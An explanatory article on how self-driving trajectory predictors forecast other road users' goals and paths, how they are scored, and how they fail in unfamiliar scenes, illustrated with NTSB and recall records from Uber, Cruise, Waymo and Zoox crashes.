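# How trajectory predictors for self-driving vehicles fail in unfamiliar scenes, and whether dynamic goal estimation helps

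## How a self-driving car forecasts where others will go

A trajectory predictor is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The car needs these estimates to plan its path, because a vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, and a gap in traffic that is open now may have closed by the time the car reaches it. Developers train predictors on recordings of real traffic, and many predictors also use a detailed map. Their forecasts work well when people drive as the map and recordings suggest, but can be badly wrong when someone doesn't. One proposed remedy is to estimate each road user's goal afresh in the current scene, instead of picking it from a set of possibilities fixed in advance.

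Self-driving software is conventionally divided into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of tracked objects, prediction extends each track into the future, and planning chooses a path for the self-driving car itself, called the ego vehicle. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), the planner uses the predicted paths to rule out routes that could end in a collision, then picks a safe one from those that remain. Real systems separate these stages less cleanly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component, the World Decoder, that predicts other road users' behaviour and also generates trajectories for the company's own vehicle. Public benchmarks usually test the forecast alone, against a recording, with no car acting on it, as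 *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### What goes in and what comes out

The main input is a few seconds of tracked motion for each road user. The track gives the road user's position at regular intervals (commonly ten per second), often with velocity, heading and a label such as "pedestrian" or "bus". The predictor usually also receives a map that shows the lanes, their boundaries, the pedestrian crossings and which lane leads into which.

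How much history a predictor gets and how far ahead it must forecast depend on the dataset. *Argoverse 2* (2023) introduced 250,000 driving scenes from six US cities, each with five seconds of observed motion and six seconds to forecast. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) released the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which is more demanding because predictors must forecast eight seconds from about one second of history. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) describes the usual task in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, as forecasting twelve positions from four. At two positions per second, that means forecasting six seconds from two seconds of history.

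The predictor outputs K possible paths for each road user, each with a confidence score. K is typically six (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*). Researchers call each path a mode. A predictor needs several modes because the same past can lead to different futures. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a car in a lane whose arrows allow both going straight and turning left. Until the driver signals or begins to turn, either is possible. A predictor limited to one path would have to pick one option or average the two, and averaging would produce a path that drivers don't take.

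### Goals first, then paths

Many predictors split the job in two. They estimate where a road user will end up, and then fill in how it gets there. *TNT* (2020), from researchers at Waymo and Google, gives the reasoning: over a moderate time horizon, a set of target states captures the possible futures well. TNT (short for Target-driveN Trajectory prediction) first predicts candidate target states from the road user's surroundings and the other traffic. It next generates a path to each target, and finally it estimates how likely each path is and keeps a small selection. If $x$ stands for the tracks and the map, and $g$ for a goal, the split amounts to

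$$p(\text{path} \mid x) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid x)\; p(\text{path} \mid g, x).$$

The equation holds for any forecast, so the gain must come from one factor being harder to predict than the other. Suppose we knew that a car would be 30 metres down the side road on the left in six seconds. Only a narrow range of smooth paths at ordinary speeds would get it there, and a network can learn to draw those fairly easily. Most of the uncertainty is about where the car will go, and splitting the task lets the network handle this by scoring possible locations one by one. Some earlier methods represented intent as a hidden variable and drew random samples from it to get varied futures. Others, such as Waymo's MultiPath, scored a fixed set of trajectories called anchors, and *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025) traces the move from those to learned anchors and to predicted goal locations.

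A road user's "goal" here is the position they will occupy when the forecast ends, six or eight seconds from now, not their final destination. It also reflects speed, so two cars in the same lane, one braking and one not, have different goals along the same line. A driver who will spend the whole forecast waiting at a red light has a goal at the stop line, wherever they go afterwards. This is a crude stand-in for intention, but anyone can read the correct goal directly from the recording.

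A predictor estimates a road user's goal from the scene and from a learned intention prior. In the scene, a turn lane, a crossing or a lane centreline suggests where people tend to go. The prior is a set or distribution of likely goals fixed during training, for instance as anchors or as a memory bank of past examples. Scene cues can greatly reduce error. Ettinger and colleagues trained a baseline neural network on the Waymo data with and without the map. For vehicles, the average error of the closest predicted path fell from 2.63 metres to 1.54 when they added the map, and to 1.34 when they also added traffic signals and interactions between road users. But a map doesn't always help. On the Argoverse 2 data, a simple recurrent network with a map prior had a final error of 12.71 metres, against 8.28 for the same kind of network without one, when each could predict only one path. *Argoverse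 2* calls the result surprising and takes it as a sign that those baselines use the map poorly.

Traffic rules help a predictor by narrowing the set of futures it has to consider, but relying on them is risky because drivers break them. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that human drivers speed, cross solid lines, run red lights and turn from lanes not meant for turning. A left turn from a straight-on lane contradicts the lane cue, and if such turns were rare in the training data, it also contradicts the learned prior. If none of the candidate goals lies near where the driver ends up, every predicted path will be wrong, because the second half of the method only draws paths to the goals it receives.

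### How researchers score a forecast

Three error measures dominate the field. Write $y_t$ for the true position of a road user at future step $t$, with $T$ steps in all, and $\hat{y}^{\,k}_t$ for the position on predicted path $k$. The minimum average displacement error is the mean distance between the true path and the closest of the K predicted ones:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_t - y_t \right\rVert .$$

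The minimum final displacement error compares only the endpoints:

$$\text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k}\; \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\,k}_T - y_T \right\rVert .$$

A miss occurs when even the best endpoint is too far off, and the miss rate is the share of the $N$ scored road users for whom that happens. With the common two-metre threshold,

$$\text{MR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\text{minFDE}_K^{(i)} > 2\text{ m}\right].$$

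Researchers also average minADE and minFDE over road users, as *Recover to Predict* (2026) explains. Papers use different conventions, which matters when comparing their results. Some, including *LMR* (2023), compute minADE on the path with the smallest final error, which may not have the smallest average error. Miss rates from Argoverse 2 and Waymo are also not on the same scale. Argoverse 2 counts a miss when no predicted endpoint is within two metres of the true one. Waymo instead uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's heading, and its size depends on speed, so a forecast for a slow pedestrian has to be more accurate than one for a fast car.

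All three measures take the best of the K attempts, and it is easy to underrate how generous that is. Here is an invented case. The ego vehicle approaches a junction, and an oncoming car turns left across its lane. The predictor had offered these six futures for the oncoming car:

| Predicted path | Final error | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, steady speed | 7.0 m | 0.45 |
| Straight on, slowing | 3.8 m | 0.20 |
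| Straight on, speeding up | 9.3 m | 0.12 |
| Moving one lane to the right | 9.0 m | 0.10 |
| Left turn, taken fast | 2.4 m | 0.07 |
| Left turn, taken slowly | 0.5 m | 0.06 |

This forecast is excellent by the standard measures, with a minFDE of 0.5 metres and no miss, even though its most probable path is 7 metres off and its probability-weighted average error is about 6.1 metres. The two left turns together get a probability of 13 percent. A planner that acted on the most probable path would have expected the oncoming car to stay out of its way. A more cautious planner might have braked because of the 13 percent, in which case the low-probability path would have been useful. The minFDE is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the probabilities.

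One common correction, Brier-minFDE, adds $(1-p)^2$ to the final error, where $p$ is the probability of the closest path. In the example, this gives $0.5 + 0.94^2 \approx 1.38$. If the predictor had given the slow left turn a probability of 0.45, the score would have been about 0.80. The correction therefore penalises misplaced confidence, but by at most 1, which is small compared with the favoured path's 7-metre error.

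Real predictors show the same gap. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard of December 2022, BANet, the winner of that year's challenge, had a minFDE of 1.36 metres and a miss rate of 0.19 with six paths, compared with 4.61 metres and 0.60 with one. The difference fairly illustrates how much of a good score can come from having six tries, though the figures are old for benchmark results.

Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE also "artificially improves" as the number of predictions grows, because it measures only the path closest to the true one and ignores the confidence assigned to it. They proposed mean average precision instead, which counts a confident wrong path as a false positive and averages the results over types of movement, such as left turns and U-turns. In their test, mean average precision stopped improving at three paths for the shorter horizons and six for the eight-second one.

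*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) summarises a subtler objection to training on the best of N attempts. The objection is that a model trained this way learns something like the square root of the true probability density, so it cannot match the best possible predictor. The square root flattens the distribution, which gives unusual futures too much weight. A place that is really nine times as likely as another comes out only three times as likely.

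Knoche and colleagues, however, point out that a predictor can lower its minFDE by crowding several nearly identical paths into the most likely future, because one of them will then end very close to the true endpoint. Miss rate and average precision instead reward spreading the paths out. This conflict matters for predicting unexpected behaviour, because if all six predicted paths go straight on, none covers a left turn.

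The size of a forecast error in metres doesn't show how dangerous the error is. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, a simple baseline has much lower errors for pedestrians than for vehicles because pedestrians move slowly, but *Argoverse 2* warns that a small error about a pedestrian can often matter more than a larger one about a car.

### What counts as an unfamiliar scene

Researchers call a scene out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data. The term covers quite different situations, and a method that works in one may not help in another.

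A new place is the most obvious kind of unfamiliar scene. Wang and colleagues say a self-driving car may encounter unfamiliar road geometry, different traffic densities, other driving norms and new regulations. Even two cities in one dataset can differ a good deal. Most roads in Miami follow a north-south, east-west grid, unlike most roads in Pittsburgh.

Drivers can also behave in new ways in a familiar place. For example, a driver might turn left from the straight-on lane at a junction that is in the training data and whose lanes haven't changed. One such turn doesn't necessarily mean that the distribution has shifted, because the old distribution also includes rare events. It would shift if the frequency of such turns changed, say after roadworks closed the proper turn lane. In either case, a predictor trained on hardly any examples of the manoeuvre will give it little probability.

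The least visible change is in how the data are recorded. Road users behave as usual, but the tracks or the map reach the predictor in a different form. Ettinger and colleagues produced the Waymo tracks with an offboard system, which runs after the drive, has far more computing power than a car, and can use later observations to correct earlier estimates. In their comparison, a baseline onboard detector, which lacks these advantages, located vehicles significantly less accurately. A predictor trained on clean tracks therefore has to work from rougher ones in traffic, and Abdel Madjid and colleagues identify this mismatch as a general weakness of models that rely on past tracks. Annotation formats also vary. The first Argoverse dataset supplied only lane centrelines, while its successor supplies lane boundaries.

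Wang and colleagues use a different division, taken from statistics. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, label shift is a change in the distribution of outcomes, and concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. Noisier tracks are mainly covariate shift. When drivers at a junction start to ignore the arrows, that is concept shift, because the same approach is now followed by a different movement. A new city can easily bring all three at once.

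*Argoverse 2* reports a test of WIMP, a predictor that uses a graph of the road users and the map. When WIMP was trained on the first Argoverse dataset and tested on the second, its minFDE was 6.82 metres, compared with 2.91 when it was both trained and tested on the second. In the other direction, the error was 2.05 metres, compared with 1.14 when it was both trained and tested on the first. The test can't show how much of these increases comes from unfamiliar streets, because the datasets also differ in their rules for selecting scenes, the types of road user they include and how far ahead the predictor must forecast, which is three seconds in the first and six in the second. A model trained on three-second forecasts would do worse at six-second ones even on streets from its training data.

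### What "dynamic" and "adaptive" can mean

Engineers loosely describe many of the proposed remedies as dynamic or adaptive. Abdel Madjid and colleagues, for instance, write that Waymo's MultiPath++ "dynamically learns" its anchors, though it learns them in training, before the car encounters the scene. To specify what changes when the predictor is used, we can write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the current scene and $\theta$ is the weights, the numbers set in training.

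In some predictors, the goal candidates change with the input. Modern predictors often use queries, which are vectors that a neural network compares with its encoding of the scene to extract relevant information. A designer can fix the goal queries in training, so that every scene starts from the same ones, or have the network generate them from the scene $x$, as $q = h_\theta(x)$. DESTINE is built around the second approach. The weights of $h_\theta$ are still frozen after training, so the same scene always produces the same queries, and driving in a new city does not update the predictor. Experiments are needed to show whether $h_\theta$ generalises well enough to generate good goals in an unfamiliar scene.

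Other methods keep a running belief about the goal and revise it with every observation. Bayes' rule gives the update:

$$b_t(g) \;\propto\; b_{t-1}(g)\; p(o_t \mid g,\, o_{1:t-1}).$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ after observation $o_t$, and the last factor is how well that observation fits a driver with that goal. In an example with invented numbers, the lane cue for the car in the straight-on lane gives "straight" a probability of 0.9 and "left" 0.1. The car then slows and drifts left, which is four times as likely if the driver is about to turn left as if the driver is going straight. One such observation raises "left" to about 0.31, a second to 0.64 and a third to 0.88. These updates change only the estimate of this driver's goal, not the model's weights, and the self-driving car can discard that estimate once the driver is out of sight.

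Any predictor that the car reruns on fresh tracks will also change its forecast, so the boundary between these predictors and those that keep an explicit belief about a driver's goal is a bit fuzzy. An explicit belief carries the earlier estimate forward and determines how much each new observation counts. However, a goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the driver does. Evidence also takes time to arrive, and the self-driving car keeps moving in the meantime.

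Test-time adaptation, in the form that updates weights, changes $\theta$ itself after deployment. Wang and colleagues place adaptation at the end of a cycle that starts with gathering data and runs through training and deployment. Forecasting suits it unusually well because the labels cost nothing. Six seconds after a six-second forecast, the car has seen what the other driver did, provided it kept that driver in view. It can compute the error $L$ between forecast and outcome $y$ and take a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce it:

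$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

Only weight updates alter the trained model; generating queries or revising beliefs leaves the weights as the developers tested them. An updated predictor is one that nobody has tested in quite that form, and a bad update can spoil forecasts that used to be right. The predictor can revise a belief while the driver is still turning, but a weight update that needs the full outcome has to wait until the turn is over, so it can only help with later forecasts.

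## Crashes and recalls in which the forecast was wrong

Benchmarks measure forecast errors in metres, but on the road an error matters when it changes what the car does. A few American crash records describe such cases. The most thorough comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates selected accidents. For most other incidents, the main public document is a recall report, a few pages in which a company notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, of a safety defect. A recall of a self-driving fleet is usually a software update to cars the company still owns, and the update is often finished before the company files the report.

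Companies write their own recall reports, and none of the reports below gives the predictor's architecture, its training data or the probabilities it assigned to other futures. The reports are decent evidence that a forecast was wrong, but they reveal little about why.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The SUV was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last ten seconds from data the software recorded.

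To forecast movements, Uber's software first classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then generated several possible paths from the typical goal of that class and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already found it. If the software classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, for example, it would usually assign the goal of travelling along that lane with the traffic. This is a simple form of the goals-first method, in which the goal follows from the class and the lane.

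When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and used whatever goal the new class had. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, but only while it continuously classed them as pedestrians.

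The woman walked from the SUV's left to its right. Uber's software assigned her these classes and paths:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | In the SUV's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | No |
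| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the lane to the left | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's own lane | Fully |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's own lane | Fully |

The sensors detected her about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and the software tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed her class, it discarded the record of her steady sideways movement, which was the best evidence that she was crossing. Whenever a class held for a moment, the software applied the lane goal and predicted a vehicle or a cyclist moving along the road. A person at walking pace moves about 15 centimetres between the readings at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds, which is very little from which to work out a direction.

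With 1.5 seconds left, the software again treated her as a stationary object, now partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency only then. It did so because it found her already in the SUV's path, according to the NTSB, and not because it had forecast that she would cross.

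The software then held off braking for a second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, for any emergency that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber said it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, and with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

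By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within Uber's two braking limits, with 26 metres covered while the braking builds up and 16 at full permitted force. The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. A correct forecast at that moment would have left barely enough room to stop within those limits, while one made two seconds earlier would have left more than enough.

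The NTSB attributes the wrong path to a combination of three faults: the software never identified her as a pedestrian, it discarded her history when her class changed, and it had no goal for crossing outside a crosswalk. Adding a crossing goal for pedestrians would not have helped on its own, because the software never classed her as one. Classing her correctly and consistently might have been enough even without that goal, because the existing rules let the software forecast a crossing from measured velocity. Keeping her history would have preserved several seconds of sideways movement, but the NTSB doesn't describe how the software would have weighed that against the lane goal.

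The NTSB is less clear about why the classification failed. In one passage, it says the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. But it describes no mechanism by which a missing crosswalk could affect the classifier, and in its later analysis it attributes the failure to the difficulty of identifying objects. The crosswalk rule adequately explains why the software gave her no goal, but probably not why it misclassified her.

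Uber later changed both parts of the forecast so that its software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left, which prevented the crash in the simulation. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version contained other changes. Because classification had also improved, the result can't show how much the new goal contributed.

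The scene was familiar to Uber, but its software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. This is a different problem from a shift in how people behave. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. Uber had trained them for it. The city counted 66 people on foot along that stretch on one day in June 2018, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number. On the central reservation, a decorative brick pattern looked like a footpath, next to signs directing people to the crosswalk.

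The NTSB names the operator's inattention, not the forecast, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The forecast appears in a separate finding that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its software's known limits.

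The braking rules also contributed substantially to the crash. Uber had the SUV's factory emergency braking switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated how its safety systems would have responded with perfect sensors, and found that they would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of 20 simulated variations of the woman's walk, the SUV missed her because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Uber's software detected the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's would have started to brake. A late forecast was therefore not necessarily fatal, but it was much more dangerous in a car whose rules forbade hard braking at the last moment.

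### San Francisco, June 2022

Four years after Uber's software failed to predict a conflict, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, braked because it wrongly predicted one, and another vehicle hit it.

On 3 June 2022 the Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes an oncoming vehicle travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car predicted that this vehicle would turn right. Both cars would then have been turning into the same street, so the forecast implied a severe front-end collision. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. The other vehicle moved out of the turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's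 right rear.

This is the clearest example here of a scene cue producing a wrong goal. Cruise wrote that the vehicle's position in the right-turn lane "reasonably indicated" a right turn, and that forecast would have been correct for most drivers in that lane.

The vehicle's speed was evidence against a right turn. Cruise doesn't give the layout, but if the corner had a radius of 12 metres, taking it at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of about 2.7 times gravity, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. A driver who wanted to turn would have had to slow to about 15 mph first. Hard braking at 7 m/s² does that in about 20 metres, so a right turn was still physically possible until the vehicle was roughly that close to the corner. But the predicted probability of a turn should have fallen with every metre that the vehicle covered without slowing. A predictor that puts a lot of weight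 on the lane will respond slowly to this kind of evidence.

Cruise does not report how far away the other vehicle was when the Cruise car braked, or whether the predictor had also predicted a path straight on and with what probability. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the predictor left out the true path or ranked it too low. Cruise also refers to the other vehicle's "sudden change of direction", but this describes the vehicle's path, and the driver may have meant to go straight on all along.

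Cruise says the software braked hard as a reasonable choice between two risks, taking the one with the least potential for a serious collision. But in its statement of the safety risk, Cruise acknowledges that the software may not have correctly predicted the other vehicle's change of path or reacted to it sufficiently. As a remedy, Cruise released new software on 6 July 2022 that, among other things, improved prediction in similar conditions. Cruise determined that the updated car would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, but it published no test results and did not say whether the fix changed the predicted goals, their probabilities or the planner's response to them.

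The recall covered 80 units of the driving software, every one that was running the affected release at the time of the crash. Cruise said this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns made before the update. The rate may well be very low, but it can't be estimated precisely from a single event. By the usual statistical formula, one event in that many turns is compatible with anything from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. That total is also the wrong denominator for judging the predictor, because it includes turns with no oncoming traffic. A better test would be how often the forecast was right when an oncoming vehicle in the turn lane was going much too fast to turn, a situation that may have occurred only a handful of times.

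Cruise quotes the police report, which named the other vehicle as the "party at most fault" because it was in the right-turn lane at an unreasonable speed. This finding assigns responsibility under traffic law but doesn't make the forecast correct, and a self-driving car has to cope with drivers who break the rules.

The recall is weaker evidence of a defect than it may appear. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), which includes the text cut off in the official form, NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the appropriate way to inform the public, and Cruise agreed in deference to the agency. But Cruise had already taken the crash seriously enough to stop its fleet from making unprotected left turns and to shrink the area in which the cars operated. It gradually brought the turns back after the update.

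### A towed pickup and an articulated bus

In two recalls from 2023 and 2024, the software incorrectly predicted how an unusual vehicle would move. Such errors have little to do with where a driver wants to go.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns two collisions with a towed pickup in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was improperly driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup a few minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

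Waymo traces the problem to a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle is at a significant steering angle. The pickup faced backwards, so its rearmost axle was its front axle, whose wheels steer. Because those wheels were turned, the pickup stayed askew and partly in the next lane throughout the tow, instead of falling into line behind the truck as towed vehicles normally do. Waymo states that its software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion" of a vehicle in this position.

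Waymo's filing doesn't state what the software predicted. The predictor may have expected the pickup to swing back behind the tow truck, which would have cleared the lane, or it may have treated the pickup as an ordinary vehicle that would move in the direction it was pointing. The tow truck was also misusing the turn lane, so a lane cue would have suggested that it was about to turn. A wrong model of motion is the most likely explanation, because Waymo's description of the defect mentions only the angle of the towed vehicle, but the filing doesn't rule out that a wrong goal for the truck contributed.

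Two cars separately hit the same pickup after making the same kind of mistake, which makes a one-off sensor glitch less likely. The second car also did not benefit from the first car's experience. Waymo began updating the fleet on 20 December and finished on 12 January. The recall covered 444 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, which suggests that the weakness may have gone unnoticed for well over a year until the cars met a sufficiently unusual vehicle. Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare but does not say how many similar tows its cars passed safely.

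On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's sensors first detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. As the bus moved into the lane ahead, its rear section blocked the view of the front section. The bus then slowed down, but Cruise's software kept calculating that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

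The Robot Report, a robotics news site, gives the impact speed as about 10 mph. It also reports Cruise's explanation that the software had recognised the bus as articulated and therefore predicted that the rear would follow the path of the front. This is normally a sensible way to model such a bus, but here the software gave more weight to an assumption about the hidden front section than to the slowing of the visible rear section. With a cruder predictor that extrapolated the speed of whatever was in front of it, the car would probably have braked earlier.

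The software missed that the bus was slowing down, so it predicted a goal too far down the road. The error began with its estimate of the bus's current motion rather than with a guess about the driver's destination. A method that recomputes goals from the scene would have made the same mistake if it had received the same phantom front section as input.

Cruise's record describes the mechanism in more detail than Waymo's does. It gives the sequence (both sections of the bus visible, then the front hidden, then the bus braking close to the car within a few seconds) and traces the fault to a software release on 12 January 2023, about ten weeks before the crash. Cruise had therefore introduced the fault itself, in a city where articulated buses were already running. The record omits whether the linked-section model was learned from data or written by engineers, and how often the same sequence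 had occurred without a collision. Cruise updated its cars on 25 March, two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 units.

### Later cases, 2024 to 2026

The most direct later admission of a bad forecast comes from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, without injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the situation behind the crash, in which another vehicle creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the robotaxi might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane, plan its path accordingly, and be unable to respond in time when the vehicle stopped.

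A robotaxi that expects a car to pull out would normally slow down, and Zoox does not describe the path that its robotaxi planned. It may have steered for the space that the other car would have left behind it, in which case a car that stopped would still be in the way. Unusually, Zoox blames the confidence of the forecast. A car creeping forward may pull out or stop, so a predictor should keep a fair amount of probability on the driver stopping. The common benchmark measures ignore probabilities, so they would miss this fault if one of the six predicted paths ended with the car stopped in the driveway.

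NHTSA adopted Zoox's diagnosis, attributing the risk to an inaccurate prediction when another vehicle slowly approaches at a right angle and stops. Zoox said it had confirmed the 40 mph threshold through simulation and analysis. It paused its driverless cars after the crash, resumed first in lower-speed areas, and had updated all 270 affected units on public roads by 17 April. Like Cruise, it published no figures on how the new software handled the scene.

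Two other recalls concern unnecessary braking. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 cars that might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up close behind. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes: a wrong forecast of the follower's immediate path, reduced sensor precision at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. Cruise doesn't say which cause applied to which incident, so we can't tell from the recall how many were due to the predictor. The recall followed an NHTSA investigation that began in December 2022 with three rear-end collisions, all with a safety driver on board. NHTSA asked for the recall so that it could close the case, and Cruise maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

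Zoox had a similar case in San Francisco on 28 April 2024. A motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. Zoox reported that its software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit the back of the car. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another motorcycle had hit a Zoox car that braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. Zoox told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither issue was a defect, but it filed a recall in March 2025 (The Robot Report, *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles*, 2025).

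Uber delayed emergency braking to try to avoid crashes like these. A company can reduce unnecessary braking by requiring more certainty before its cars brake, but the cars then brake later when the danger is real. A better forecast reduces both unnecessary and late braking.

The record for 2026 is thinner. In August, the robotaxi developer Avride recalled 223 units because the software might change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance from other vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* traces the recall to an NHTSA investigation of 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. Neither NHTSA's summary of the defect nor Avride's account of how the investigation began attributes the incidents to a wrong forecast. A car that cuts in front of another may have mispredicted the other car's path, failed to detect that car, or had a planner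 that accepted too small a gap.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-enthusiast site's summary of the company's filing, describes a Waymo crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Then passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, and it moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. If that summary is right, the car stopped following a valid instruction as soon as the officer was out of sight, whereas Cruise's software had relied for too long on an assumption about a hidden part of a bus. AutoSpies doesn't report what the Waymo car had predicted about the other vehicle, which may have been hidden until the last moment.

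Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, but it mentions no finding about a forecast. Waymo's other large recalls of 2026 concern the car's own route. One covers 3,791 vehicles that might drive onto flooded roads, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), and another covers 3,871 that might enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

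## Predictors that choose from a fixed set of destinations

In a crash like Cruise's in San Francisco, the predictor may have left out the other vehicle's true path or ranked it too low. Better scoring might have corrected a low ranking, but it could not have supplied a missing path. Predictors that choose from a fixed set of destinations can fail in both ways, and which fault is more likely depends on how the designers built the set.

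### Missing goals and badly ranked goals

A coverage error occurs when no candidate goal, even after correction, is near where the road user ends up. A ranking error occurs when there is a good candidate but the predictor gives it a low probability or discards it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor places its candidate goals on lane centrelines and can then shift each one by up to 2 metres. A car turns into a driveway, and when the forecast ends it is 8 metres from the nearest centreline. The best the predictor can do is take the nearest goal and shift it straight towards the car, which leaves an error of 6 metres. If $C$ is the set of candidates, $r$ the largest correction and $y$ the true endpoint, then

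$$\text{minFDE}_K \;\geq\; \min_{g \in C} \lVert g - y \rVert - r \;=\; 8 - 2 \;=\; 6 \text{ m}.$$

No probability appears in this bound, so better scoring cannot reduce the error. Raising K from 6 to 600 wouldn't help either.

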